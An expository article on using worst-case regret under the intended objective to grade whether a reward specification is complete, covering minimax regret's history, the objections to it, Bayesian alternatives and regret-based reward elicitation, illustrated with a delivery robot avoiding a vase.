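# Worst-case regret under the intended objective as a test of whether a specification is complete

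## The criterion and the terms it needs

Worst-case regret under the intended objective measures how far an AI system can fall short of what its designer wanted while doing very well on what the designer wrote down. The setting is reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act in ways that maximize a numerical reward. The designer chooses the reward, which usually captures only part of what they care about. For example, a designer who rewards a delivery robot for speed probably doesn't want it to knock over a vase in the hallway.

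*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) gives three reasons why even careful people leave rewards incomplete. People find it very hard to put exact numbers on how strong their preferences are. A reward needs such a number for every action in every state. People can also confuse how good a state is in itself with how useful it is for reaching other good states.

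An incomplete reward can still be good enough. For example, leaving vases out of the reward does no harm if the robot never has a reason to go near the vase. A specification is whatever the designer gives the system, usually a reward function. Under one proposed test, a specification is good enough if every policy that scores best or nearly best on it loses little under every objective the designer might plausibly have meant.

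### Policies, returns and visitation frequencies

The standard model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a probability distribution over starting states, transition probabilities, a reward function r and a discount factor γ below 1. At each step the system takes an action a in its current state s and receives the reward r(s, a). The next state is random, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and it is deterministic if it always takes the same action in the same state. The return of a policy is its expected total reward, where a reward t steps in the future is multiplied by γ^t.

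Much of the theory gets simpler after a change of variables. Instead of listing what a policy does in each state, one can count how often it does it, with later visits discounted. These counts are the policy's visitation frequencies, or occupancy measure:

$$f(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s,\ a_t = a)$$

With γ = 0.9, a policy that is certain to take action a in state s at steps 0 and 2, and at no other time, has f(s, a) = 1 + 0.81 = 1.81. That pair contributes 1.81 times r(s, a) to the return. Summing over all pairs gives the whole return, r · f.

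So the return is linear in the frequencies. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes the set F of all achievable frequencies as a polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners all come from deterministic policies. A linear function on such a solid always reaches its maximum at some corner, so at least one optimal policy is deterministic, whatever the reward.

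### What the designer wants and what the system gets

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) separates the question of what the task is from the question of which reward should convey it. In its example, a designer, Alice, has a task in mind and writes a reward for a learning agent, Bob. The intended objective, or true reward, is the reward function that would express what Alice wants. Bob usually optimises a proxy reward, a stand-in that Alice wrote or learned from data. Karwowski and colleagues think it is often more appropriate to treat a reward as a proxy than as the objective itself, because perfectly capturing a complex real-world task in a reward is impractical.

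Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a common way to fit language models to people's preferences. People compare outputs, and developers train a reward model to predict which ones people prefer. Developers then train the language model to score well on the reward model, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes as a proxy for the true objective.

People know some things about the intended objective, but nobody has written it down in full. The plausible set, denoted 𝓡, contains every reward function that could be the intended objective given what people know now. According to Regan and Boutilier, this knowledge can come from bounds that a user or an expert states in advance, answers to questions, and inferences from the user's behavior.

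More data does not always shrink the set to a single reward function. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show that several reward functions can fit the same demonstrations or comparisons equally well even when the data are unlimited. They also note that this ambiguity is harmless if all the rewards that fit lead to the same outcome in the application at hand. Whether a reward is complete therefore depends on how it is used. A reward that is complete for a robot in an empty warehouse can be badly incomplete for the same robot in a museum.

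### Regret, and a robot with a vase in its way

The regret of a policy under an objective is the best return achievable under that objective minus the return the policy gets under it. Max regret is the policy's largest regret over the plausible set. Minimax regret is the smallest max regret that any policy can achieve. In the notation of Regan and Boutilier, lightly adapted:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(f, r) = \max_{g \in F} r \cdot g - r \cdot f$$

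$$\mathrm{MR}(f, \mathcal{R}) = \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \mathrm{Reg}(f, r)$$

$$\mathrm{MMR}(\mathcal{R}) = \min_{f \in F} \mathrm{MR}(f, \mathcal{R})$$

Suppose a robot can take a short route that passes close to a vase, take a detour, or stay still. Two objectives are plausible. The three options return 10, 8 and 0 if only speed matters, and −6, −1 and 0 if care matters.

| Policy | Return if only speed matters | Return if care matters | Regret if only speed matters | Regret if care matters | Max regret | Worst-case value |
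|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 10 | −6 | 0 | 6 | 6 | −6 |
| Detour | 8 | −1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Stay still | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The short route is optimal if only speed matters. If care matters, its regret is 6, because staying still would have scored 0 instead of −6. The detour isn't the best under either objective, but its maximum regret of 2 is the lowest of the three. Under the minimax regret rule, which goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage, the robot therefore takes the detour. As Regan and Boutilier explain, the rule guarantees that no other policy would have done better by more than the minimax regret, whichever plausible objective turns out to be the true one.

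The rival criterion, worst-case value or maximin, ranks each policy by its lowest return over the plausible set, without comparing it with the best alternative. Staying still ranks first, with a lowest return of 0. Compared with the detour, the robot gives up 8 points of speed to avoid a loss of 1 if care matters. Regan and Boutilier consider maximin policies generally too conservative for this kind of reason.

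Worst-case value also depends on where each objective has its zero. Adding 5 to all three returns in the "care matters" column leaves the differences between them unchanged, so every regret stays the same. But the worst-case values become −1, 4 and 0, so maximin now favours the detour.

The robot can also randomise among the three options in the table. If it takes the short route with probability 1/7 and the detour otherwise, its regret is 2 × 6/7 = 12/7 when only speed matters, and 6 × 1/7 + 1 × 6/7 = 12/7 when care matters. Its max regret is then about 1.71, a little better than the detour's 2, and no other mixture beats it. Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, likewise treat the minimax regret policy as a randomisation over deterministic policies. Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets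 of Policies*, search only deterministic policies, mainly for computational reasons, but acknowledge that randomised ones may do better on some problems.

Lutz and colleagues write "worst-case regret" where Regan and Boutilier write "max regret". For a policy, "max regret" is the safer name because the worst-case regret of a specification is a different quantity. Learning theorists mostly study regret that builds up while an agent is learning. In Kevin Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the main theoretical interest is how fast this total grows over time. The robot's regret belongs to a fixed policy and does not build up in this way.

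### Grading a reward instead of choosing a policy

Minimax regret is useful to someone who chooses the policy. A designer who supplies a reward function has less control, because the system optimises the reward and the designer must accept whichever policy results. A test of the reward therefore has to cover every policy that could result.

Call the specified reward r̂, and let e be a tolerance, the amount by which the trained policy may miss the optimum. The policies that could come out are

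$$F_e(\hat r) = \{\, f \in F : \hat r \cdot f \ \ge\ \max_{g \in F} \hat r \cdot g - e \,\}$$

and the worst-case regret of the specification is the largest max regret among them:

$$W_e(\hat r, \mathcal{R}) = \max_{f \in F_e(\hat r)} \mathrm{MR}(f, \mathcal{R})$$

The specification is adequate at level d, with tolerance e, if W_e(r̂, 𝓡) ≤ d. This means that every policy within e of the specification's optimum has regret at most d under every objective in the plausible set.

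The largest max regret in F_e(r̂) is always at least the minimax regret, MMR(𝓡). This is because F_e(r̂) always contains at least one policy, and MMR(𝓡) is the minimum max regret over all policies.

Minimax regret and the specification's worst-case regret are easy to confuse, but they call for different remedies. If minimax regret is high, the designer doesn't yet know enough about the objective to write any reward that would pass, and only learning more about it will help. If minimax regret is low but the specification's worst-case regret is high, the reward is at fault, because a policy with small losses exists but optimising this reward does not reliably produce it.

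At zero tolerance, the robot's "speed only" reward has one optimal policy, the short route, so its worst-case regret is 6. The "care matters" reward sounds safer, but its worst-case regret is higher, at 10, because its only optimal policy is to stay still. Averaging the two objectives gives returns of 2 for the short route, 3.5 for the detour and 0 for staying still. The detour is therefore optimal, and its worst-case regret is 2.

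No reward has a worst-case regret as low as the minimax regret of 12/7. Since returns are linear, a reward that makes the 1/7 mixture optimal must give the short route and the detour equal returns. The short route is then optimal too, and its max regret is 6. More generally, every reward has a deterministic optimal policy, so no reward can have a worst-case regret below the lowest max regret of any deterministic policy.

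At zero tolerance, a designer can reach that bound exactly by giving a reward of 1 whenever the system's action matches the deterministic policy with the lowest max regret, and 0 otherwise. This is not much use in practice, since a designer who could write such a reward would already have done the planning. But it shows that the best possible grade is minimax regret over deterministic policies, which Lutz and colleagues compute when they look for a single policy.

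Abel and colleagues require more of a reward. In one of their definitions, a task is a set of acceptable deterministic policies, and a reward expresses the task if every acceptable policy comes within some ε of optimal and every other policy scores lower. They prove that some tasks have no such reward. The adequacy criterion requires only that every policy near-optimal under the reward be acceptable, so an acceptable policy may still score badly. In the robot example, if a max regret of 6 or less counts as acceptable, the short route and the detour are acceptable and staying still is not. A reward that gives the detour 1, staying still 0 and the short route −1 meets the adequacy criterion at zero tolerance, because its only optimal policy is the detour. It does not express the task under Abel and colleagues' definition, because the short route is acceptable but scores below staying still.

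Regret is one way to grade a reward by what an optimiser will do with it. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) proposes another, which is to choose a reward model with a small gap between the value the model assigns to the policy trained on it and that policy's true value. The aim is similar, to find a reward model that the trained policy cannot exploit, but the two measures can disagree. A reward model that rated every policy 5 points too high would have a gap of 5, but optimising it would still give zero regret.

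### Ties, tolerance and units

The word "every" in the criterion matters even when the system optimises perfectly, because several policies can tie for the optimum. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes*, give an example from network defence. A defender can place up to one unit of reward on a decoy square in a small grid, and earns 1 if the attacker visits it. If the defender places the whole unit, the attacker has two best paths, each worth 3, and only one passes through the decoy. The defender earns 1 if the attacker takes that path and 0 otherwise. Wu and colleagues call these the optimistic and pessimistic values of the reward. Worst-case regret uses the pessimistic value.

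Exact optimisation is rare. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) considers policies within ε of the optimum because training has finite optimisation power and will not always find the exact best. The paper also defines a class of environments in which some policy that is optimal for a proxy goal falls more than C short of the best return under the true goal. This is the same as failing the adequacy criterion at level C, with zero tolerance and only one member in the plausible set.

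Under the averaged reward, the worst-case regret depends heavily on the tolerance. The short route scores 2, 1.5 below the detour's 3.5. If the robot must commit to one of the three options, the worst-case regret stays at 2 for every tolerance under 1.5. At 1.5 the short route qualifies as nearly optimal, and the worst-case regret jumps to 6. At 3.5 staying still qualifies too, and it reaches 10. If the robot can randomise, the worst-case regret rises gradually instead. At a tolerance of 1, for example, the robot may take the short route two times out of three, which puts the worst-case regret at about 4.3. A good grade at zero tolerance can therefore offer little assurance for a system whose training error is about as large as the gap between the best and second-best policies. One of the guarantees in Wu and colleagues for agents that sometimes choose badly depends on the same kind of gap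 and weakens as the gap shrinks.

Something similar holds in Stackelberg games, where a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2023) lets the follower choose any response within δ of its best and assumes it picks the one that is worst for the leader. The payoff the leader can guarantee never rises as δ grows, and beyond a certain threshold it can drop suddenly. The paper admits only responses strictly closer than δ, because including those at exactly δ can leave the leader with no best strategy. Under this convention, the robot's short route would be admitted only when δ is above 1.5, instead of at 1.5.

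These numbers can't be interpreted without their units. Alexander Turner's thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) points out that multiplying a reward by 10 leaves its optimal policies unchanged but multiplies every regret by 10. The objectives in the plausible set therefore need a common scale before anyone compares losses across them. If the "care matters" returns are multiplied by 10, the detour's max regret rises from 2 to 10, level with staying still. With any larger multiplier, staying still has the lowest max regret of the three.

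The tolerance has the same problem on the specification side. Suppose the designer uses the sum of the two objectives instead of their average. The returns are now 4, 7 and 0. The ranking is the same, but the short route is now 3 below the best, so a tolerance of 1.5 no longer includes it. Doubling the returns does not make the robot any safer, so it makes more sense to state the tolerance as a share of the range between the best and worst returns.

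A plausible set can also be so wide that no specification passes. Suppose it contains an objective r and its opposite, −r. A policy's regrets under the two always add up to the difference between the best and worst returns under r, so at least one of them is half that difference or more. For the robot's speed objective, the difference is 10, so adding its opposite to the plausible set makes the minimax regret, and therefore the worst-case regret of every possible reward, at least 5. Turner similarly proves that for large sets of objectives, if the system cannot learn anything about the true reward, every policy loses at least half of the value at stake under some objective in the set. Rewriting the reward does not help in that situation, and a specification can pass at a useful level only after someone has narrowed the plausible set.

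## Savage's minimax regret rule and the objections to it

Minimax regret comes from statistics, where the unknown was originally a fact about the world rather than someone's preferences. Abraham Wald's *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950) treated statistics as a choice among actions whose results depend on an unknown state of nature. For someone who can't assign probabilities to the states and average over them, Wald suggested judging an action by its worst result, which is the worst-case value criterion. According to Manski's *Econometrics for Decision Making* (2019), Wald claimed only that this criterion seemed reasonable when the experimenter had no prior distribution.

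In a 1951 article on Wald's theory, Leonard Savage measured each action against the best action available in the same state. Replacing the states of nature with plausible reward functions gives minimax regret over a plausible set. Wang and Boutilier's *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion* (2003) makes a substitution of this kind for users whose preferences are only partly known.

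Savage didn't claim much credit for the minimax regret rule. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972; revised from the 1954 edition), he says that Wald always proposed the rule based on worst-case value but had more than foreshadowed the one based on regret. In the problems Wald considered typical, the best achievable result is zero in every state, so the two rules coincide. Savage wrote "loss" instead of "regret" because "regret" seemed too emotional to him.

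### What regret gains over worst-case value

Savage argues against choosing by worst-case value with the example of a ladder that may be defective. Replacing the ladder has a value of −1 whether or not it is defective. Using it has a value of 1 if it is sound and −10 if it is defective. If a test can ever pass a defective ladder, worst-case value favours replacing the ladder whatever the test shows. This is because relying on the test gives an expected value below −1 when the ladder is defective, while replacing the ladder never gives less than −1.

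Without a test, minimax regret also favours replacement if the owner can't randomise, since the maximum regret is 2 for replacing the ladder and 9 for using it. But with a test that is right 95% of the time, using the ladder only if it passes gives an expected regret of 0.45 if the ladder is defective and 0.1 if it is sound, so minimax regret favours relying on the test. Manski finds the same contrast in medicine. In common trial designs, the minimax regret rule comes close to choosing the treatment with the best average outcome, whereas the maximin choice doesn't depend on the trial data.

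Regret also does not depend on an arbitrary zero point. Under worst-case value, adding 5 to the "care matters" returns moved the robot's choice from staying still to the detour, and a larger constant can do more harm. With γ = 0.9, adding 2 to that objective's reward at every step adds 20 to each of its returns. The lowest returns over the two objectives are then 10 for the short route, 8 for the detour and 0 for staying still, so worst-case value picks the short route, the policy most dangerous to the vase. Minimax regret still picks the detour.

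Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951), a RAND memorandum that became a book chapter in 1954, compares decision rules by the axioms they satisfy. Minimax regret, unlike worst-case value, satisfies the axiom that adding a constant to every payoff in one state must not change the ranking of actions. But it violates the axiom that adding an action must not change the ranking of the existing ones, which worst-case value satisfies. A rule that satisfies both axioms, ranks all actions, respects dominance and ignores the labels of the states must weigh every state equally, which amounts to treating them as equally likely.

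### Losses need a common unit

Regret still depends on the scale of each objective, as multiplying the "care matters" returns showed. Dividing the "speed" returns by 20 also changes the robot's choice. The maximum regret stays at 6 for the short route, but falls to 1 for the detour and from 10 to 0.5 for staying still. If the robot can't randomise, it now stays still, even though the speed objective ranks every policy and every mixture of policies as before.

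This objection undermines grading as much as choosing. At zero tolerance, the "speed only" reward had a worst-case regret of 6 and the "care matters" reward had 10. After the division, the figures are 6 and 0.5, so "care matters" now ranks as the better specification.

Savage thought the unit of regret was sometimes obvious, such as when money, lives or hospital bed days are a good enough stand-in for what matters. The choice is also easy when a venture can only succeed or fail and every plausible objective assigns 1 to success and 0 to failure. Regret is then a loss in the probability of success. Treating success as equally valuable under each objective is still a judgment, though. In other cases, someone has to normalise the rewards before comparing them, and the choice of method can affect the result.

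A designer who only needs a pass or a fail can also avoid comparing objectives by setting a separate limit on regret for each one. If the limits are 3 points of speed and 1 point of care, the detour passes, with regrets of 2 and 1. Rescaling an objective together with its limit doesn't change the result. Setting the limits still takes judgment, but the designer can set each one by considering a single objective. Avoiding the comparison is harder when a rule has to choose one policy, because several policies may pass, or none.

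### An option that nobody takes

Suppose the robot gets a fourth option, moving the vase somewhere safe and skipping the delivery. This option is worth −5 if only speed matters and 10 if care matters.

| Policy | Regret if only speed matters | Regret if care matters | Max regret with four options | Max regret with three options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 0 | 16 | 16 | 6 |
| Detour | 2 | 11 | 11 | 2 |
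| Stay still | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Move the vase | 15 | 0 | 15 | not available |

If the robot can't randomise, the new option changes its choice from the detour to staying still, even though the robot never moves the vase. The option raises the best achievable return under "care matters" from 0 to 10, which adds 10 to every old policy's regret in that column. A new option that does not beat the old best under any objective leaves the old policies' regrets unchanged.

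The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954 and considered it very serious. Savage compared the behaviour to a customer buying duck instead of chicken or ham because the butcher also has geese. No single ranking of the options can produce such choices. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) therefore represents regret minimisers by choice functions, which give the acceptable options separately for each menu.

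Randomising helps in this example but not in general. A robot that can randomise does best by taking the detour with probability 5/8 and moving the vase with probability 3/8, so it uses the new option. Its maximum regret is about 6.9. But suppose moving the vase is worth −100 under speed instead of −5. The best policy is then always to stay still. The robot mixed the short route and the detour before the new option was added, and now it uses none of the three. Savage showed that this can happen over whole ranges of payoffs, not just at isolated values.

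Manski replies that independence from added options has no value in itself, and that violating it matters only if doing so lowers welfare. A unique minimax regret choice is never plainly inferior, because no other option is at least as good in every state and better in some. Savage himself replied that changing a choice when an option is added looks natural in a group. A banquet committee about to agree on chicken might hear that goose is available and compromise on duck. A set of plausible objectives is a bit like that committee, since the policy has to do tolerably well under each of them.

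Other defenders build menu dependence into the axioms. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, unifies several such systems and treats failures of independence as a behavioural sign of ambiguity, which is uncertainty that a person does not reduce to probabilities. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) cites eight axioms from Stoye that together imply the minimax regret rule. Hayashi (2008), in *Regret aversion and opportunity dependence*, gives a broader model in which people can dislike regret and still judge some states more likely than others. These results show that menu-dependent choice can follow a coherent set of principles, but not that a designer ought to accept them. Someone who shares Chernoff's intuition will reject the axiom that abandons it.

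The objection is weaker for grading. Under the average of the two objectives, moving the vase scores 2.5 and the detour still scores highest, at 3.5. The robot therefore still takes the detour, but the worst-case regret of the averaged reward rises from 2 to 11. The increase is useful information if the robot really can move the vase, because following the averaged reward now means missing a much better outcome under "care matters".

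The objection is more serious when a designer compares specifications. A reward for staying still has a worst-case regret of 10 with or without the fourth option, but adding that option changes it from worse than the averaged reward to slightly better. The sensible precaution is to fix the comparison class, the set of policies that count as alternatives, before grading. Otherwise a designer could improve a grade just by leaving good policies out of the comparison, and a grade for a robot without a gripper would not carry over to one with a gripper. In a Markov decision process, the states, actions and transition probabilities already determine the comparison class.

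### Plans that the robot abandons midway

In problems with several steps, added options can make a plan unstable. Suppose the robot can move the vase only during the first minute and cannot randomise. At the start it compares four policies and plans to stay still. A minute later the fourth policy is no longer available, so the robot compares the remaining three and takes the detour, although it has learned nothing about the objective. If it kept the fourth policy in the comparison, it would stick to its plan. In *Context dependence and consistency in dynamic choice under uncertainty* (2008), Hayashi examines how far choices can depend on the available opportunities and still be consistent over time.

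New information can have a similar effect. Savage imagines Peter, who is sure that 55% of voters backed a measure, and Paul, who is sure that 45% did. They must make one joint bet on the majority after seeing a random sample of 1,001 ballots. If they agree in advance to follow the sample, the largest loss either expects falls from 0.5 to about 0.0008. But once they see the ballots, one of them will probably want to break the agreement. Savage considered this a serious objection, especially when the people concerned never made the agreement.

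Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, explain why the rule gives so little guidance once the data have arrived. It ranks complete plans beforehand and has no natural counterpart for ranking actions afterwards. If the problem has an equilibrium when treated as a game against nature, the minimax regret plan is also the best plan under one particular set of probabilities, the least favourable prior. Updating that prior on the data would justify continuing with the plan, but the prior need not match anybody's beliefs.

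In the three-option problem, the robot's least favourable prior assigns a probability of 5/7 (about 71%) to the objective under which only speed matters. The short route and the detour then have the same expected return, so the robot loses nothing by mixing them. Once the robot can also move the vase, for a return of −5 under speed and 10 under care, that probability drops to 11/24 (about 46%), even though the designer's wishes have not changed.

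The usual reply is to commit to a whole policy. This is easier for a machine than for Peter and Paul, because a policy already covers every state and a developer can compute it once and leave it fixed. The problem returns if the system recalculates minimax regret at each step.

None of this weakens the criterion as a way to grade a specification. The trained system maximises the expected discounted total of one reward, so a plan that is optimal at the start remains optimal later. If the designer grades the reward again from a new starting state or with a smaller plausible set, the number will probably change because the second grade measures regret under different conditions.

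### Probabilities instead of a worst case

Savage eventually gave up on minimax rules. In a 1958 lecture, *Recent Tendencies in the Foundations of Statistics*, he described them as an attempt to remove nearly all judgments except value judgments, and said the attempt had only "the formal appearance of success". The preface to the 1972 edition of his book lists them among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics.

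One of Savage's examples is an even-money bet, offered in the 1950s, that internal combustion engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. Following minimax regret means tossing a coin to decide whether to take the bet, even though almost anyone at the time would have had a firmer opinion about it.

Another example is estimating an unknown frequency from 100,000 observations, with a penalty equal to the squared error. The minimax estimate moves the observed proportion slightly towards one half. Its expected penalty is about 0.6% lower than that of the observed proportion if the true frequency is exactly one half, but higher if the true frequency is more than 0.04 away. Using the minimax estimate therefore gives worse results at almost every frequency in exchange for a tiny gain in the worst case. The same objection applies to grading specifications, because the one with slightly better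 worst-case regret could be much worse under nearly every other plausible objective.

The Bayesian alternative puts a probability distribution on the plausible set. In the notation for returns and visitation frequencies, the expected regret of a policy f is

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Reg}(f,r)] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{g \in F} r \cdot g\Big] - \mathbb{E}[r] \cdot f$$

The first term does not depend on f, so minimising expected regret is the same as maximising expected return, as Lim and Park note. The chosen policy no longer depends on the zero points, adding an option that nobody would take does not change it, and a Bayesian who updates on new data has no reason to abandon the plan. If the system learns nothing about the objective while acting, a designer can also convey this choice exactly by specifying the average reward 𝔼[r]. Under minimax regret over randomised policies, a reward that conveys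 the choice exactly may not exist.

The Bayesian rule still needs a common unit. With equal probabilities the robot takes the detour, but dividing the speed returns by 20 makes it stay still. The rule also needs probabilities, and Manski points out that Bayesians have long struggled to say where these should come from, and that default priors affect decisions too. Sometimes a rough estimate is enough, since the detour is the robot's best choice for any probability of "only speed matters" between 1/9 and 5/7.

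A compromise is to allow a range of probabilities and minimise the largest expected regret over that range. If the probability that only speed matters lies between 0.2 and 0.6, the largest expected regrets are 4.8 for the short route, 1.6 for the detour and 6 for staying still.

Expected regret can make a risky specification look good. If there is a 5% chance that care matters, the "speed only" reward has an expected regret of 0.3, even though its regret is 6 when care matters. Whether 0.3 or 6 is the better grade depends on how much the designer trusts the 5% estimate.

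Savage accepted minimax regret as a rule of thumb in some cases. When the largest possible loss is small compared with what is at stake under the alternatives, a person can reasonably accept it without settling an argument about probabilities. This defence suits grading well, because expected regret is an average of regrets and can never exceed the largest of them. A specification with a worst-case regret of 2 therefore has an expected regret of at most 2 under every probability distribution on the same plausible set. A poor grade is less conclusive, because the objective that produces the largest regret may be very unlikely.

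## Asking users about rewards until regret is small

The most direct way to narrow the plausible set is to ask the person whose preferences it describes. Questions take time and patience, so someone has to decide when to stop. In work first presented in 2009, Regan and Boutilier stop asking once minimax regret is acceptably low. On this view, a reward can stay vague wherever more precision would not change the policy.

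### Rewards inside a polytope

In their model, the plausible set is a polytope in the space of rewards. Each entry r(s, a) is a coordinate, and each piece of knowledge is a linear inequality. An expert who says an entry lies between 2 and 5 supplies two inequalities. A user who prefers policy f to policy g supplies one, r · f ≥ r · g, because returns are linear in visitation frequencies. Each answer removes part of the polytope, so no policy's max regret can rise.

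Suppose the delivery robot's true objective is a weighted average, with weight t on "care matters" and 1 − t on "only speed matters". The short route then returns 10 − 16t, the detour 8 − 9t and staying still 0. If t can be anything from 0 to 1, the plausible set is a line segment with the two original objectives at its ends. The minimax regret is still 12/7, the same as with only those two objectives, because a fixed policy's regret is a convex function of the reward and so reaches its maximum over a polytope, such as this segment, at a corner.

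### Finding the worst reward

Written as an optimisation problem, minimax regret looks simple:

$$\min_{f \in F,\ \delta}\ \delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad r \cdot g - r \cdot f \le \delta \ \text{ for all } g \in F,\ r \in \mathcal{R}$$

The objective and the constraints are linear in f and δ, but there are infinitely many constraints. Keeping only those for the corners of the polytope leaves a finite number, but still too many to handle. With 10 states, 5 actions and a separate interval for each of the 50 reward entries, the polytope has 2^50 corners, or about a thousand trillion.

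Few of those constraints affect the answer, so Regan and Boutilier generate them one at a time. A master problem, an ordinary linear programme, finds the best policy against a short list of rewards, each paired with its own optimal policy. A subproblem searches the whole plausible set for the reward under which that policy has the most regret. If this regret exceeds the master problem's δ, the new pair joins the list and the master problem runs again. If not, the policy is a minimax regret policy and the loop ends.

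For the robot, the loop could start with one reward on the list, "only speed matters". The master problem picks the short route, with a regret of 0. The subproblem finds "care matters", under which the short route's regret is 6. With both rewards on the list, the master problem returns the mixture that takes the short route one time in seven, with a regret of 12/7. The subproblem finds no reward that gives this mixture a higher regret, so the loop stops after two rounds.

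The subproblem takes the most computation. It has to choose the reward r and the best policy g for that reward together, and its objective multiplies the two unknowns. Regan and Boutilier turn it into a mixed-integer programme, a linear programme in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. Each 0–1 variable records whether the adversary's policy takes a given action in a given state, so the problem with 10 states and 5 actions needs 50 of them. Solution times for such programmes can grow exponentially with the number of 0–1 variables. A better encoding is unlikely to remove this difficulty, because Xu and Mannor proved in 2009 that computing minimax regret for uncertain rewards is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Worst-case value is much easier to compute, since its subproblem only has to find the reward that gives a fixed policy its lowest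 value.

Regan and Boutilier also tried a linear relaxation, which lets the 0–1 variables take fractional values, turning the subproblem into an ordinary linear programme. Any reward it finds still lies in the plausible set, and pairing that reward with its optimal policy gives a valid constraint. But the relaxation may miss a worse reward. If the loop stops without finding it, the reported regret is lower than the true worst case and can't be relied on as a guarantee.

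### Choosing the next question

The simplest question is a bound query, which asks whether r(s, a) is at least some number b. Either answer adds one inequality. Regan and Boutilier compare two rules for choosing what to ask about. The first picks the entry with the widest remaining interval and asks about its midpoint, so the answer halves that interval. The other, the current-solution rule, also weights each entry by how much it matters to the policies under comparison. The version in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs* (Regan and Boutilier, 2011) multiplies the width of each interval by f(s, a), the frequency with which the current minimax regret policy takes action a in state s. Given an interval of width 10 with a visitation frequency of 0.1 and one of width 2 with a frequency of 5, the first rule picks the wider interval, but the current-solution rule picks the narrower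 one because it scores 10 rather than 1.

Regan and Boutilier (2010) report in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* that, in their 2009 tests, questions based on the current minimax regret solution reduced regret very quickly and led to provably optimal policies with very little information about the reward. A specification can therefore be complete for a task even when much of the reward is unknown.

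According to Regan and Boutilier, minimax regret is also much more effective in practice than worst-case value for choosing which questions to ask. This is partly because a low worst-case value may only mean that every policy does badly under some reward. Max regret bounds how much the user could gain from a better-informed choice, so it shows whether another question could be worth asking.

The robot example shows that the best policy can be known while the reward is still uncertain. Suppose the true weight on care, t, is 0.6. The robot first asks whether t is at least 0.5. The user says yes, and minimax regret falls from 1.71 to 0.78. The robot then asks whether t is at least 0.75. The user says no, and minimax regret falls to 0, because t must now lie between 0.5 and 0.75 and the detour is optimal for every t from 2/7 to 8/9. Further questions could narrow the range of t but would not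 change the robot's route.

At this point the designer can also write a reward that passes the adequacy test. Suppose that what remains of the plausible set is an interval for each entry, and that the designer specifies the midpoints, r̂. Since minimax regret is zero, some policy f is optimal under every plausible reward. Take any policy g within e of optimal under r̂, and any plausible reward r. The mirror image of r through the midpoint, 2r̂ − r, is plausible too, so f does at least as well as g under it. It follows that

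$$r \cdot (f - g) = 2\,\hat r \cdot (f - g) - (2\hat r - r) \cdot (f - g) \le 2e$$

The worst-case regret of the midpoint reward is therefore at most twice the tolerance. With perfect optimisation it is zero, even if several policies tie. A reward on the edge of the plausible set can have higher worst-case regret. For example, if t lies between 2/7 and 1/2, the detour is always optimal. But a specification with t = 2/7 makes the short route equally good, and the short route has a regret of 1.5 if t is actually 1/2.

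### When the answers or the model are wrong

The procedure depends on the true reward being in the plausible set. If nobody thinks the vase matters much, the designer might start with t between 0 and 0.25. The short route is optimal throughout that range, so the computed regret is zero and the procedure ends without any questions to the user. But if care is all that matters, the robot's regret is 6. Regan and Boutilier's tests don't measure this risk, because in their random problems of 2010 and 2011 they drew a true reward first and then placed the intervals around it.

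Truthful answers matter for the same reason. If the true weight is 1 and the user wrongly says it is below 0.75, the procedure chooses the detour and reports zero regret, although the detour's regret is 1. Later questions cannot correct the mistake because they all concern weights below 0.75. Regan and Boutilier left noisy answers to future work.

People's answers may also be consistently biased. A common way to give meaning to a number like b is to ask people to compare a sure outcome with a gamble. *A Study in Preference Elicitation under Uncertainty*, a University of Waterloo thesis, cites strong psychological evidence that people's choices about risk systematically depart from expected utility theory, which this procedure assumes. The thesis shows that the procedure can be incompatible with cumulative prospect theory, which describes those choices better. Another approach avoids asking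 for numbers. In Weng and Zanuttini's *Interactive Value Iteration for Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Rewards* (2013), the system is given only the order of the possible rewards, and a tutor compares sequences of them. The set of rewards consistent with the tutor's answers is again a polytope.

The method also needs the transition probabilities, because computing a policy's visitation frequencies requires them. Uncertainty about those probabilities calls for different planning methods.

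### Keeping up with a person who is waiting

An interactive system has to recompute minimax regret after every answer, and solving a mixed-integer programme each time is too slow for all but small problems. In their 2010 paper, Regan and Boutilier reduce the work by listing in advance the policies that the adversary could choose. These are the nondominated policies, meaning those that are optimal for at least one plausible reward. When t can be anything from 0 to 1, the robot has three: the short route for t up to 2/7, the detour for t between 2/7 and 8/9, and staying still for t above 8/9.

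The list lets the subproblem take one policy at a time instead of choosing a reward and a policy together. For each policy on the list, a small linear programme finds the reward that gives that policy the greatest advantage over the current candidate. The largest of these advantages is the max regret. On random problems with 3 to 7 states, this took about a tenth as long as the mixed-integer method.

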